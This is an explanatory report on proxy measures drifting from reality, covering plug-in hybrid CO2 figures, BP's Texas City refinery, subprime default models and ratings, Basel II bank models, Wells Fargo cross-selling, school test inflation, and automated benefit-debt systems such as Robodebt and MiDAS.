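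On-board meters show a similar pattern across the EU. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 percent more than their official figures, rising to 323 percent for cars from 2022 and 401 percent for those from 2023. On 3 September 2026, the European Environment Agency published readings for cars registered in 2024 (EEA, 2026). The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed about 220,000 plug-in hybrids in the new data. Its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives an average of 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-ins emitted only 14 percent less.

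A year earlier, T&E had found emissions of 138 g/km on the road against an official 28. The gap grew from 386% to 500% of the official figure, but only from 110 to 121 g/km, an increase of a tenth. The percentage rises faster because it divides by an official figure that is already small and still falling. The gap in grams matters more for the climate, while the percentage shows how little a buyer can now learn from the official figure.

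Most of the plug-in gap is initial misfit, since the gap was already 265 percent in the first year of meter data. Its growth since then is drift. Drift also affects the average for all cars, because sales can shift towards cars with the larger gap. Across all the makes Díaz and colleagues examined, the average gap was 18 percent without plug-in hybrids and 47 percent with them.

Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28 percent, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Nearly all of the reduction on the road came from fully electric cars. Without them, the official average fell by 16 percent, but estimated emissions on the road fell by 1 percent.

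### A known gap that nobody closed

Approval authorities reviewed individual cases, checking whether each model had passed the test according to the rules. Comparisons between test results and results on the road came mostly from outsiders. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) notes that the 2026 study is the tenth in a series that ICCT began in 2012. Regulators and carmakers had been able to read about the growing gap for five years before the new test arrived.

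After the 2024 study, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, called the drivers' logs "not fully representative" and argued that the official meters had not run for long enough to show a trend, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA had a point about the trend, as the revised German series rises more slowly. But the official meters showed a larger gap than the logs had. The European Commission's first results from the meters, which CarExpert reported, put petrol cars 23.7 percent and diesels 18.1 percent above their official values, and plug-in hybrids at 3.5 times theirs.

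The Commission now has its own evidence of the gap and a legal duty to monitor it. In 2023 the EU adopted lower utility factors, to take effect in two steps. The first came in 2025, and the second was due on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models. Steinmetz and colleagues estimated that the new factors would reduce the plug-in gap from around 300 percent to about 200 percent in 2027. On-road emissions would still be three times the official figure.

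One day before that date, the Commission proposed to keep the 2025 factors until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Potter, in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, reports that the change would apply retroactively. The Commission wants to encourage longer electric ranges and give manufacturers time to invest. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone aplazar a 2030 actualización del cálculo de CO2 para híbridos* (2026), it acknowledges that official and real figures differ but argues that postponement keeps the gap "stable".

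The record gives little support for that last claim. The gap grew every year from 2021 to 2024, before any correction took effect. The 2025 factors are stricter than the ones behind those figures, so the gap should start from a lower level. But under a fixed curve, the assumed share of electric driving still rises whenever a manufacturer extends a car's range, which the Commission wants to encourage. The gap will stay stable only if drivers of longer-range cars also charge them more, which they haven't done so far.

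Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposed freeze and asked for it to last beyond 2029, while T&E wanted the Commission to keep the correction, according to ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026). In February 2026, three German research institutes had also warned against weakening the correction, after a study of around one million vehicles that Öko-Institut (2026) describes. The freeze is not yet law. A committee of national representatives was due to vote on 8 December 2026, and part of the package must also go before the European Parliament and the Council.

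The money at stake helps explain why better evidence has not settled the matter. Under a lower utility factor, each plug-in hybrid offsets fewer petrol cars in a manufacturer's average, so the manufacturer has to sell more electric cars or risk a fine. A technical correction to the proxy therefore also tightens the target. The longer the EU waits, the larger the correction has to be, and the more it costs the companies that planned around the old figures.

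Another remedy would tie the targets directly to emissions on the road. EU law requires the Commission to study a mechanism that would use meter readings to adjust each manufacturer's performance from 2030. Díaz and colleagues propose to start in 2027 and to lower a manufacturer's future CO2 targets if its gap grows. This would remove much of the reward for improvements that exist only in the laboratory, but it would also turn the meter readings into a target. Manufacturers build the meters into their cars, and they collected all the readings in the 2021–2023 data. They must show the authorities that the meters are accurate, but once fines depend on the readings, the EU will need another source to check them against. The drivers' logs have faults, but they could provide that check because no manufacturer controls them.

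### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. An instrument that could read only the bottom few feet showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board published its findings on the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries and published *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* the same year.

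Besides the misleading instrument, which failed suddenly on one day, both investigations found a slower problem in how BP judged safety. Its managers relied mainly on the personal-injury rate, the number of recordable injuries for a given number of hours worked. This rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and strains, which are common enough to count each year. Managers could learn very little from it about process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. Corroded pipes, broken alarms and overdue repairs may injure nobody for years and then kill many people at once.

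By 2004, BP's Texas City refinery had an injury rate well below the industry average. Three workers died there that year, but such a rate counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, and added that other companies did the same.

Leaks and vapour releases were a closer measure of process safety than injuries were. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same vent stack between 1994 and 2004, a period that began under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. It also found that recorded leaks and spills across the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

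The refinery's injury rate was the wrong measure of explosion risk from the start, so this is mainly a case of initial misfit rather than drift. The leak figures suggest that the gap then widened, but they cover only three years, and staff may have become more willing to report leaks. ICCT can compare fuel use with laboratory figures, but nobody has a record of the refinery's true explosion risk to compare with its injury rate. A single explosion isn't enough to establish that risk, because even a well-run refinery has some chance of an accident.

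As with the cars, people knew about the fault before anyone corrected it. Three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 had led British regulators to urge the company to measure major hazards separately from injuries. At Texas City itself, the safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Managers were also under pressure to cut costs, and the injury rate gave them no reason to think that the cuts were doing harm. (Why people grow used to warnings like these, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, is a separate question.)

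After the accident, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry agree on measures of process safety. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that has companies count leaks by severity and track earlier signs of trouble, such as overdue inspections and demands on safety equipment.

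## How did credit models and sales targets drift in finance?

A lender learns whether a loan was good only months or years after making it. Until then, banks, investors and regulators rely on models that use past loans to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The gap between estimated and actual defaults can therefore widen for years before anyone can measure it. American subprime mortgages, which went mainly to people with damaged credit histories, are the best-documented case because economists have compared predicted and actual defaults for each year's loans.

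### What investors could not see

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, divide what a lender can know about a borrower into hard information, which others can verify, and soft information, which they can't. Hard information includes the credit score, usually a FICO score, which summarises how someone has handled debt but leaves out income and assets. It also includes the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information is what a loan officer picks up from interviewing the applicant or reading the file carefully, for instance that the applicant may soon lose their job or that the appraiser has inflated the home's value.

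Collecting soft information takes staff time, and a lender has less reason to spend that time if someone else will bear the loss when a borrower defaults. In securitisation, a lender sells its loans to be pooled and turned into bonds, and the investors who hold the bonds then bear the loss. Lenders securitised about 30 percent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants with the same credit score and can interview them all for $100,000. The interviews would identify ten who would default, at a loss of $40,000 each. If the lender sells 30 percent of its loans, it can expect to bear $280,000 of the $400,000 loss, so the interviews pay for themselves. If it sells 85 percent, it can expect to bear only $60,000, so the interviews cost more than they save the lender.

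In Uday Rajan and his co-authors' theoretical model, investors understand all this and pay less for every loan with that score. Lenders still don't bring back interviews, because a lender that screened its borrowers could not prove it and would get the same price as one that didn't. Borrowers with that score can become riskier even if every score is accurate and nobody falsifies anything. Rajan explained in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that the same hard information "can mean something very different" with and without securitisation.

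Interest rates suggest that lenders did stop using soft information. If lenders set rates partly on what they learn in interviews, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio should explain little of the difference between one borrower's rate and another's. Together they explained 3 percent of the variation in 1997, 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also moved closer together, and did so faster at low scores, where an interview has more to add. Lenders probably didn't come to rely on credit scores because the scores had improved, since better scores should have made defaults easier to predict, and defaults became harder to predict.

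### A model fitted on older loans

To test this, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other recorded terms to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within two years. They then kept its coefficients fixed and applied it to loans from each later year. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error they report.

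| Year of loan | Predicted to default, % | Defaulted, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate halved, and the average credit score of new borrowers rose from 611 to 639. Anyone who relied on these figures would have thought that subprime lending was becoming much safer. Until 2003 it was becoming somewhat safer, since actual defaults fell too, but by less than the model predicted. As in the invented housing department, the gap was already widening while the outcome improved. (The 2006 figure is probably too low, because the data end in May 2008 and some of those loans had not yet run for two years.)

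The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, where soft information matters most. The researchers also compared fully documented loans with loans that had little or no documentation of income and assets. Without documents, a lender depends more on what it can find out for itself. Using a model refitted every year, they found no significant difference in errors between the two groups for loans from 2001 and 2002. For 2006 loans, the model underpredicted defaults by 20.1 points for poorly documented loans and 9.8 points for fully documented ones. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal districts, so differences in local economies are unlikely to explain the gap.

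A model might also fail on later loans even if lenders had not changed their behaviour. As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues fitted models to poorly documented loans from the first years of the data and predicted defaults on those from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, neither significantly different from zero, and they did not vary with score or loan-to-value ratio. The results for fully documented loans were less consistent, with almost no error for 1999 but a significant one of 1.8 points for 2000.

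Refitting the model on more recent loans reduced the error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans, but the errors remained too large. The 2006 predictions also had an unrealistic advantage, because they used two-year results for 2005 loans, which nobody could have had in 2006. Collecting data over a longer period, a common remedy for a weak model, could make the predictions worse by mixing loans from before and after the change in lenders' behaviour.

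The evidence that the gap widened is stronger than the evidence about why. The researchers had only yearly, market-wide securitisation figures, so their case rests on securitisation and prediction errors rising together and on the errors being largest where the theory implies they should be. They tested some rival explanations. If cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, interest rates at a given score should have spread out, but they converged. If borrowers had learned to inflate their scores before applying, the scores should have dropped soon afterwards, mostly among people who had started with low ones. But in a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among people with high scores.

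A related study by Seru, Vig and two other economists used jumps in the number of mortgages at particular credit scores to argue that securitisation had weakened screening. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* reported new evidence against that study's findings and attributed the jumps to industry rules of thumb about which borrowers were likely to default. The dispute does not affect the default rates in the table, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming securitisation for the whole gap.

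All these figures come from the 2009 working paper. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), keeps the main result and the comparison with the Lucas critique. The working paper describes lenders who stopped collecting soft information, whereas the 2015 abstract describes lenders with an incentive to make loans that looked good on whatever they reported to investors, even when unreported facts pointed to a worse borrower. The later account also covers lenders who knew about a problem and ignored it, which is closer to Campbell's warning about pressure on indicators. The abstract adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew.

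### How much falling house prices can explain

Many borrowers defaulted because house prices fell and they could neither sell at a profit nor refinance, but this can't explain the earlier errors. The national Case-Shiller house-price index did not fall below its level two years earlier until August 2007, so there was no such fall during the first two years of loans made in 2004 or before. The 2004 loans still defaulted at more than twice the predicted rate.

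For later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan. This reduced the refitted model's error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans, or about 40 percent, and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, or about 60 percent. House prices therefore explain roughly half of the error overall. No forecaster could have known these price changes in advance, so the test gives house prices more explanatory power than they could have had in a real forecast.

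The other half reflects more than lost soft information. The test uses state average prices, so the remaining error still includes the effect of much steeper falls in some cities and districts. Careless lending and falling prices can also make each other worse, since a borrower whom the lender never checked is more likely to have no savings when the house loses value. A single percentage can't show how much each contributed to defaults that needed both.

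### Mortgage ratings near the peak

Most investors relied on rating agencies to grade the bonds made from these mortgages, rather than running their own default models. A typical deal paid its bondholders in a fixed order, so the lowest-ranked investors took the first losses. If $1 billion of mortgages backed $900 million of bonds with the top rating, AAA, the mortgages could lose 10 percent before the AAA investors lost anything. This cushion is called subordination, and an agency that demands a larger one is more conservative.

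Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009), in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, examined 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, backed by about 12.1 million loans. For every half-year, they estimated a simple default model from data public at the time and used it to measure the risk of each new deal. This let them compare the cushions of deals with the same measured risk across years.

Rating standards for mortgage bonds loosened between early 2005 and mid-2007. For a given level of risk, the cushion protecting AAA bonds from losses shrank by about 13 percentage points in subprime deals and by 3 points in Alt-A deals, whose borrowers were thought to be less risky. Average cushions for subprime deals had grown until 2004, then stayed roughly flat while the loans behind them became riskier. Investors who looked only at the ratings saw no change, because a bond from 2007 had the same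 AAA rating as one from 2004.

The agencies argued that they had responded to rising risk and that nobody expected such a steep fall in house prices. Moody's told the US Senate that its loss expectations and the protection it required had risen by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. But Ashcraft and colleagues measured risk using only information the agencies could have used. They attribute about half of the decline in risk-adjusted cushions to slower growth in house prices before each deal, which had already raised the risk of default, and the rest to changes in the loans. The agencies therefore could have seen the added risk before house prices fell, but they did not raise their requirements enough to match it.

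Ratings still contained useful information. Agencies generally required larger cushions for riskier deals, and deals with larger cushions later had more defaults. But the simple model was better than the AAA and BBB cushions combined at predicting which deals would do badly. Deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied, which matches the pattern in the default models.

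The cushions shrank most at the peak in new deals, when agencies had the most business to win. Issuers paid for the ratings and could favour an agency that asked for a smaller cushion. The timing is consistent with agencies lowering their standards to keep customers, but also with agencies continuing to trust models built on better loans. Standard & Poor's revised its model in November 2007, after defaults had surged, although two-year results for the 2001 loans had been complete since the end of 2003. The revision raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent and reduced the model's reliance on the credit score.

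### Banks' own risk models under Basel II

Just as mortgage lenders responded to what investors would pay for, banks can respond to what regulators require, and a change in German banking rules gave economists an unusually good way to observe this. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the older rules, a bank generally needed the same amount of capital for any unsecured loan to a company. From 2007, the international agreement Basel II let banks use their own models to calculate the requirement, so a loan to a safer firm needed less capital. The main input was the probability that the firm would default within the next year. Banks had previously estimated this for their own use, but the estimate now also determined how much capital they had to hold.

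Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German central-bank records from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones chose the new approach. These banks had to move their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years each bank had loans under both sets of rules. The banks reported default probabilities for both groups of loans, but these probabilities affected their capital only in the portfolios they had moved.

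When two of these banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default in the same year, the bank that had moved its portfolio to the new rules reported a probability 22 to 29 percent lower, on average, than the bank still waiting for approval. Their estimates should have been about the same, but only the first bank's required capital depended on its estimate. For a typical firm, the lower probability reduced that capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that some banks are generally more optimistic than others.

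The lower estimates were also wrong. Loans under the new rules had an average predicted default rate of 1.8 percent, but 2.1 to 3.0 percent of them defaulted each year. For loans under the old rules, the average prediction was 2.6 percent and the actual rate was 1.9 to 2.6 percent. In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If banks had used actual default rates in the formula, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

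Poor models don't seem to be the reason. The models that supervisors approved first were better at telling which firms would default than those still awaiting approval. A model can rank firms correctly and still set every default probability too low, so checking its ranking would not reveal the fault. Banks also charged higher average interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from other records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, but the rates suggest that the banks understood the risk when they set prices.

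Banks' estimates were furthest below actual defaults for firms that already looked safe, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital under the formula. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks "optimised" the rules by using the discretion the rules gave them, and say that their study is not about outright fraud. But they call the behaviour strategic, which puts it close to the boundary between drift and deliberate cheating.

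Unlike the subprime gap, the difference in error between loans under the new rules and those under the old did not widen. It was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and 1.0 in 2012. The case is therefore better evidence that a gap can open when an estimate becomes a target than that the gap keeps growing. The extra error came from new lending, not from banks lowering their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Among loans under the new rules, default estimates for those made in the year after the reform were too low by about 0.8 points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for those made in the year before it. Such a gap could grow as new loans replace old ones, but the yearly figures show no sign that it did.

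Supervisors had examined every model, and the rules required a new validation each year. The comparison that exposed the problem needed data from many banks about the same firms. The central bank had collected this data, but a bank checking its own model could not see it. The later Basel III rules limit how much banks can reduce their capital requirements with their own models.

### Cross-selling at Wells Fargo

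Wells Fargo, one of the largest American retail banks, wanted customers who would stay for decades. As a proxy, it used cross-selling, measured by the average number of its products each household held. This was reasonable at first, because people who choose to keep their savings, mortgage and credit card at one bank have less reason to leave. The bank then made the number a target, with the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight", meaning eight products per household. Branch staff had sales goals that affected their pay and their jobs. By 2013 the published figure was just over six.

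A second savings account that a customer never uses raises the count but doesn't make the customer more loyal. The bank's independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017, after a scandal over accounts customers had not asked for. It describes goals so high that managers called them "50/50 plans", because only half the regions could expect to meet them. As the goals rose, customers put money into a smaller share of their new accounts. This is the best evidence of drift, because it shows that the number of products sold became a weaker sign of a customer's relationship with the bank, even when the customer had agreed to the sale. It is not a fully independent measure, since some employees moved customers' money into new accounts to make them look active.

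Regulators dealt mainly with the fraud of opening accounts without customers' consent. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and authorities in Los Angeles imposed $185 million in penalties. The bank's own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications since 2011 that customers might not have authorised. A wider review in 2017, covering 2009 to 2016, raised the total to about 3.5 million. Both reviews identified suspect accounts by how they were used, so the totals probably include some that customers had accepted and forgotten. The totals also don't show how much of the growth in cross-selling came from fraud and how much came from customers agreeing to products they didn't need.

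The fraud grew over time. According to the directors' report, internal investigators counted 63 cases of staff gaming the sales system in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Allegations rose fairly steadily from 2007 until late 2013. These figures cover only reported cases, and a bank that looks harder will find more. But the same goals put pressure on every branch, and honest employees had to compete with colleagues who cheated.

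The bank investigated employees one at a time and dismissed about 5,300 of them between 2011 and 2016. It kept its sales goals, although an internal report in 2004 had suggested reducing or removing them. The OCC's examiners had raised some 700 whistleblower complaints with the head of the retail bank in January 2010, but the agency later found no record that the examiners had followed up. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. The directors learned how many people the bank had dismissed only when the regulators announced the settlement. The bank abolished product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

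## What happened when public bodies relied on targets and automated decisions?

In the 1990s several American states began to reward and punish schools based on their pupils' scores on a state test, much as Wells Fargo did with its branches based on their product counts. Pupils in those states also sat a federal test that schools had no reason to prepare for, so researchers could compare the two sets of scores over several years. School testing is therefore one of the few parts of public administration with good evidence of drift. Governments later automated decisions about benefits, and some of those systems did far more harm to individuals, but most were wrong from the start rather than through drift.

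### Test scores in Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced a school test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), in 1992. The state wanted children to learn more and used their scores as a proxy for learning. Schools that beat their improvement goals received cash that staff could share, while schools whose scores fell faced state intervention.

The independent measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. It produces no results for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains nothing by preparing a class for it. Koretz and Barron (1998), of the RAND Corporation, compared the two tests in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. The changes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

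| Pupils and subject | Years | Change on KIRIS | Change on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade, reading | 1992–1994 | +0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth grade, maths | 1992–1996 | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Eighth grade, maths | 1992–1996 | +0.52 | +0.13 |

Reading scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, rose so much in two years that the average fourth-grader in 1994 would have outscored about 78 percent of the fourth-graders of 1992. Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP, a national test, did not improve. Its maths scores on NAEP rose, but only about as much as in the rest of the country and roughly a quarter as much as on KIRIS. Older pupils' KIRIS scores also rose, while their scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, barely changed.

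Differences in content can't easily explain this, because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly around NAEP's framework. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower NAEP scores every year, and it could widen the gap only if their effort kept falling. The gap grew after 1992, but the comparison starts that year, so it can't show whether KIRIS was a good proxy when it was new.

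Teachers could produce these results without cheating, because a test can cover only a small part of a subject and tends to cover the same parts in the same format each year. They can raise scores by concentrating on those parts. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard gave an example from New Jersey in 1988. When the state's test printed decimals one above the other, 86 percent of pupils could add them, but only 46 percent could when it printed the same kind of sum along a line. A school that practised only the vertical layout would get good marks on a test that used it, but its pupils would still struggle with the other. In a survey of Kentucky teachers that Koretz and colleagues published in 1996, a little over half said that practice tests and similar materials had contributed a great deal to their schools' gains, while only 16 percent said the same of broad improvements in knowledge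 and skills.

An earlier study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), tested this more directly. It followed a large urban district that replaced its maths test for third-graders with a similar test from another publisher. Average scores fell by about half a school year, then returned to the old level within four years. But when the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of classes, the pupils scored about half a school year below those who had taken it when it still counted. Most of the recovery therefore came from gains specific to the new test.

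Texas used its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to rate schools and to decide who could graduate from high school. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), also at RAND, found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that gains on the state's test were several times as large as gains on NAEP. The average NAEP reading score of fourth-graders in Texas rose from 212 to 217 between 1994 and 1998, on a scale that runs to 500, which was similar to the national change. Texas did clearly better than the country as a whole only in fourth-grade maths. On the state's test, Black and Hispanic pupils were rapidly catching up with White pupils, but on NAEP the gap was large and growing slightly.

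The same researchers gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. On those tests, schools with more poor children had lower average scores, as they do almost everywhere. On the state's test, that relationship nearly disappeared. Real progress in the poorer schools should have shown up on the other tests too. A more likely explanation is that these schools, which were most at risk of a bad rating, did the most to prepare for the test that decided it.

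The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, while Governor George W. Bush was campaigning on his state's school results. His supporters pointed to another RAND study from that July, which compared pupils from similar families across 44 states and found that those in Texas did best on NAEP. The two findings are compatible, because Texas schools could be good and still improve much more slowly than the state's own figures indicated.

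A state can check every school for cheating and scoring mistakes and still miss such a gap, which appears only when its results are compared with those from a second test. (Cheating also occurred, and in 2011 Georgia investigators named 178 Atlanta teachers and principals who had taken part.) Kentucky's legislature replaced KIRIS in 1998, after critics attacked its reliability and its inflated gains. The No Child Left Behind Act, which drew on the Texas approach, then required every state to test its pupils and act against schools that fell short. It also required states to take part in NAEP every two years, which let anyone compare the two sets of results, but it attached no penalty to a gap between them.

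### Robodebt

The target set for schools became less informative as teachers adapted to it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that was wrong from the start and that the people subject to it could not influence.

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, bases a person's unemployment benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The figures the tax office gets from employers often give only a total for the year. From 2015 Centrelink estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the annual total evenly, a method called income averaging.

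Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She correctly received the full A$550 while out of work, but on an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

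Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Few people on unemployment benefit do, because most claim it when their work has stopped or varies from week to week. The method was therefore least accurate for the people whose debts it calculated.

Computers had been comparing benefit and tax records for years before this, producing about 300,000 mismatches a year. Officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. They could ask an employer what it had paid in each fortnight, and they generally used averaging only when they could find nothing better. The new system automatically wrote to people asking them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, it averaged their income and raised a debt. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who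 investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the department expected about 783,000 of these interventions in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the number officers used to investigate in a year.

Automation meant that officers no longer looked for real fortnightly figures. It also extended the process from the most suspicious mismatches to nearly all of them, so a larger share of the people it reached would have been innocent even if officers had still investigated every case. The department, which described the letters as requests for information, said in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained. People who never saw the letter, or gave up, were treated as owing a debt because they had not explained.

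The department measured its progress largely by the debts it raised and the budget savings it expected from them, so a false debt counted as much as a real one. At one stage the government expected to save about A$4.7 billion. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and unwind.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that reached cabinet in 2015 still stated that no new legislation was necessary. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its method, and other people with the same problem could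 not find his rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

In his 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised unclear letters and poor support but did not question whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled his investigators. His office had looked carefully at how the department carried out the process, but did not have access to the legal advice that would have shown the process itself was wrong.

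Deanna Amato, a local-government worker in Melbourne, brought the case that settled the legal question. She challenged a demand for A$2,754, and when Centrelink obtained her actual fortnightly earnings, it found it had overpaid her by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the original debt had no valid basis. It had announced a week earlier that it would stop raising debts from income averaging alone. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that amount. It refunded this money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid A$112 million in compensation.

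The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving demands. The claimants reopened their case because of the commission's evidence that officials had known of the legal problem. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

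Robodebt's averaged income was a poor stand-in for fortnightly income from the start, in 2015, and nothing in the record suggests that it had become a worse one by 2019. The harm grew because the department applied the method to more people and kept using it for four years after its own colleagues had identified the fault. Comparing a few hundred averaged debts with payslips before the launch would have exposed the fault.

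### Automated fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

The US state of Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records to detect fraud. One method spread the earnings an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits appeared to have earned money while claiming. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, or if the answers failed the software's checks, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without any employee's involvement. State law then required the person to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a disputed $1,000 became a debt of $5,000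 before interest.

Fully automated findings continued until August 2015, about 22 months. Lawyers for claimants, among them a clinic at the University of Michigan's law school, noticed how many of the accusations had no evidence behind them, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 put pressure on the agency to re-examine them. In 2017 the agency reported on its review:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Wrong, % |
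|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 |

The lower rate in the second row does not show how much the employees contributed, since the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. Almost half of the accusations that a person handled were still wrong, so a human step did not guarantee a sound decision. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Like Robodebt, MiDAS was wrong from its launch. Its rising count of fraud cases could have looked like success to anyone who didn't check whether the accused had lied.

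In the Netherlands, software mostly decided whom officials would investigate. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 to 2019 it used a model trained on past applications to score each new one for the risk of error or fraud. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that staff weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they couldn't assess the grounds for suspicion. For part of that time the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful discrimination.

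The software caused only part of the damage. When parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the cost, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, even if a small sum or a single signature was missing. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros as a result. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Fraud teams working by hand also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because those parents used the same childminding agency.

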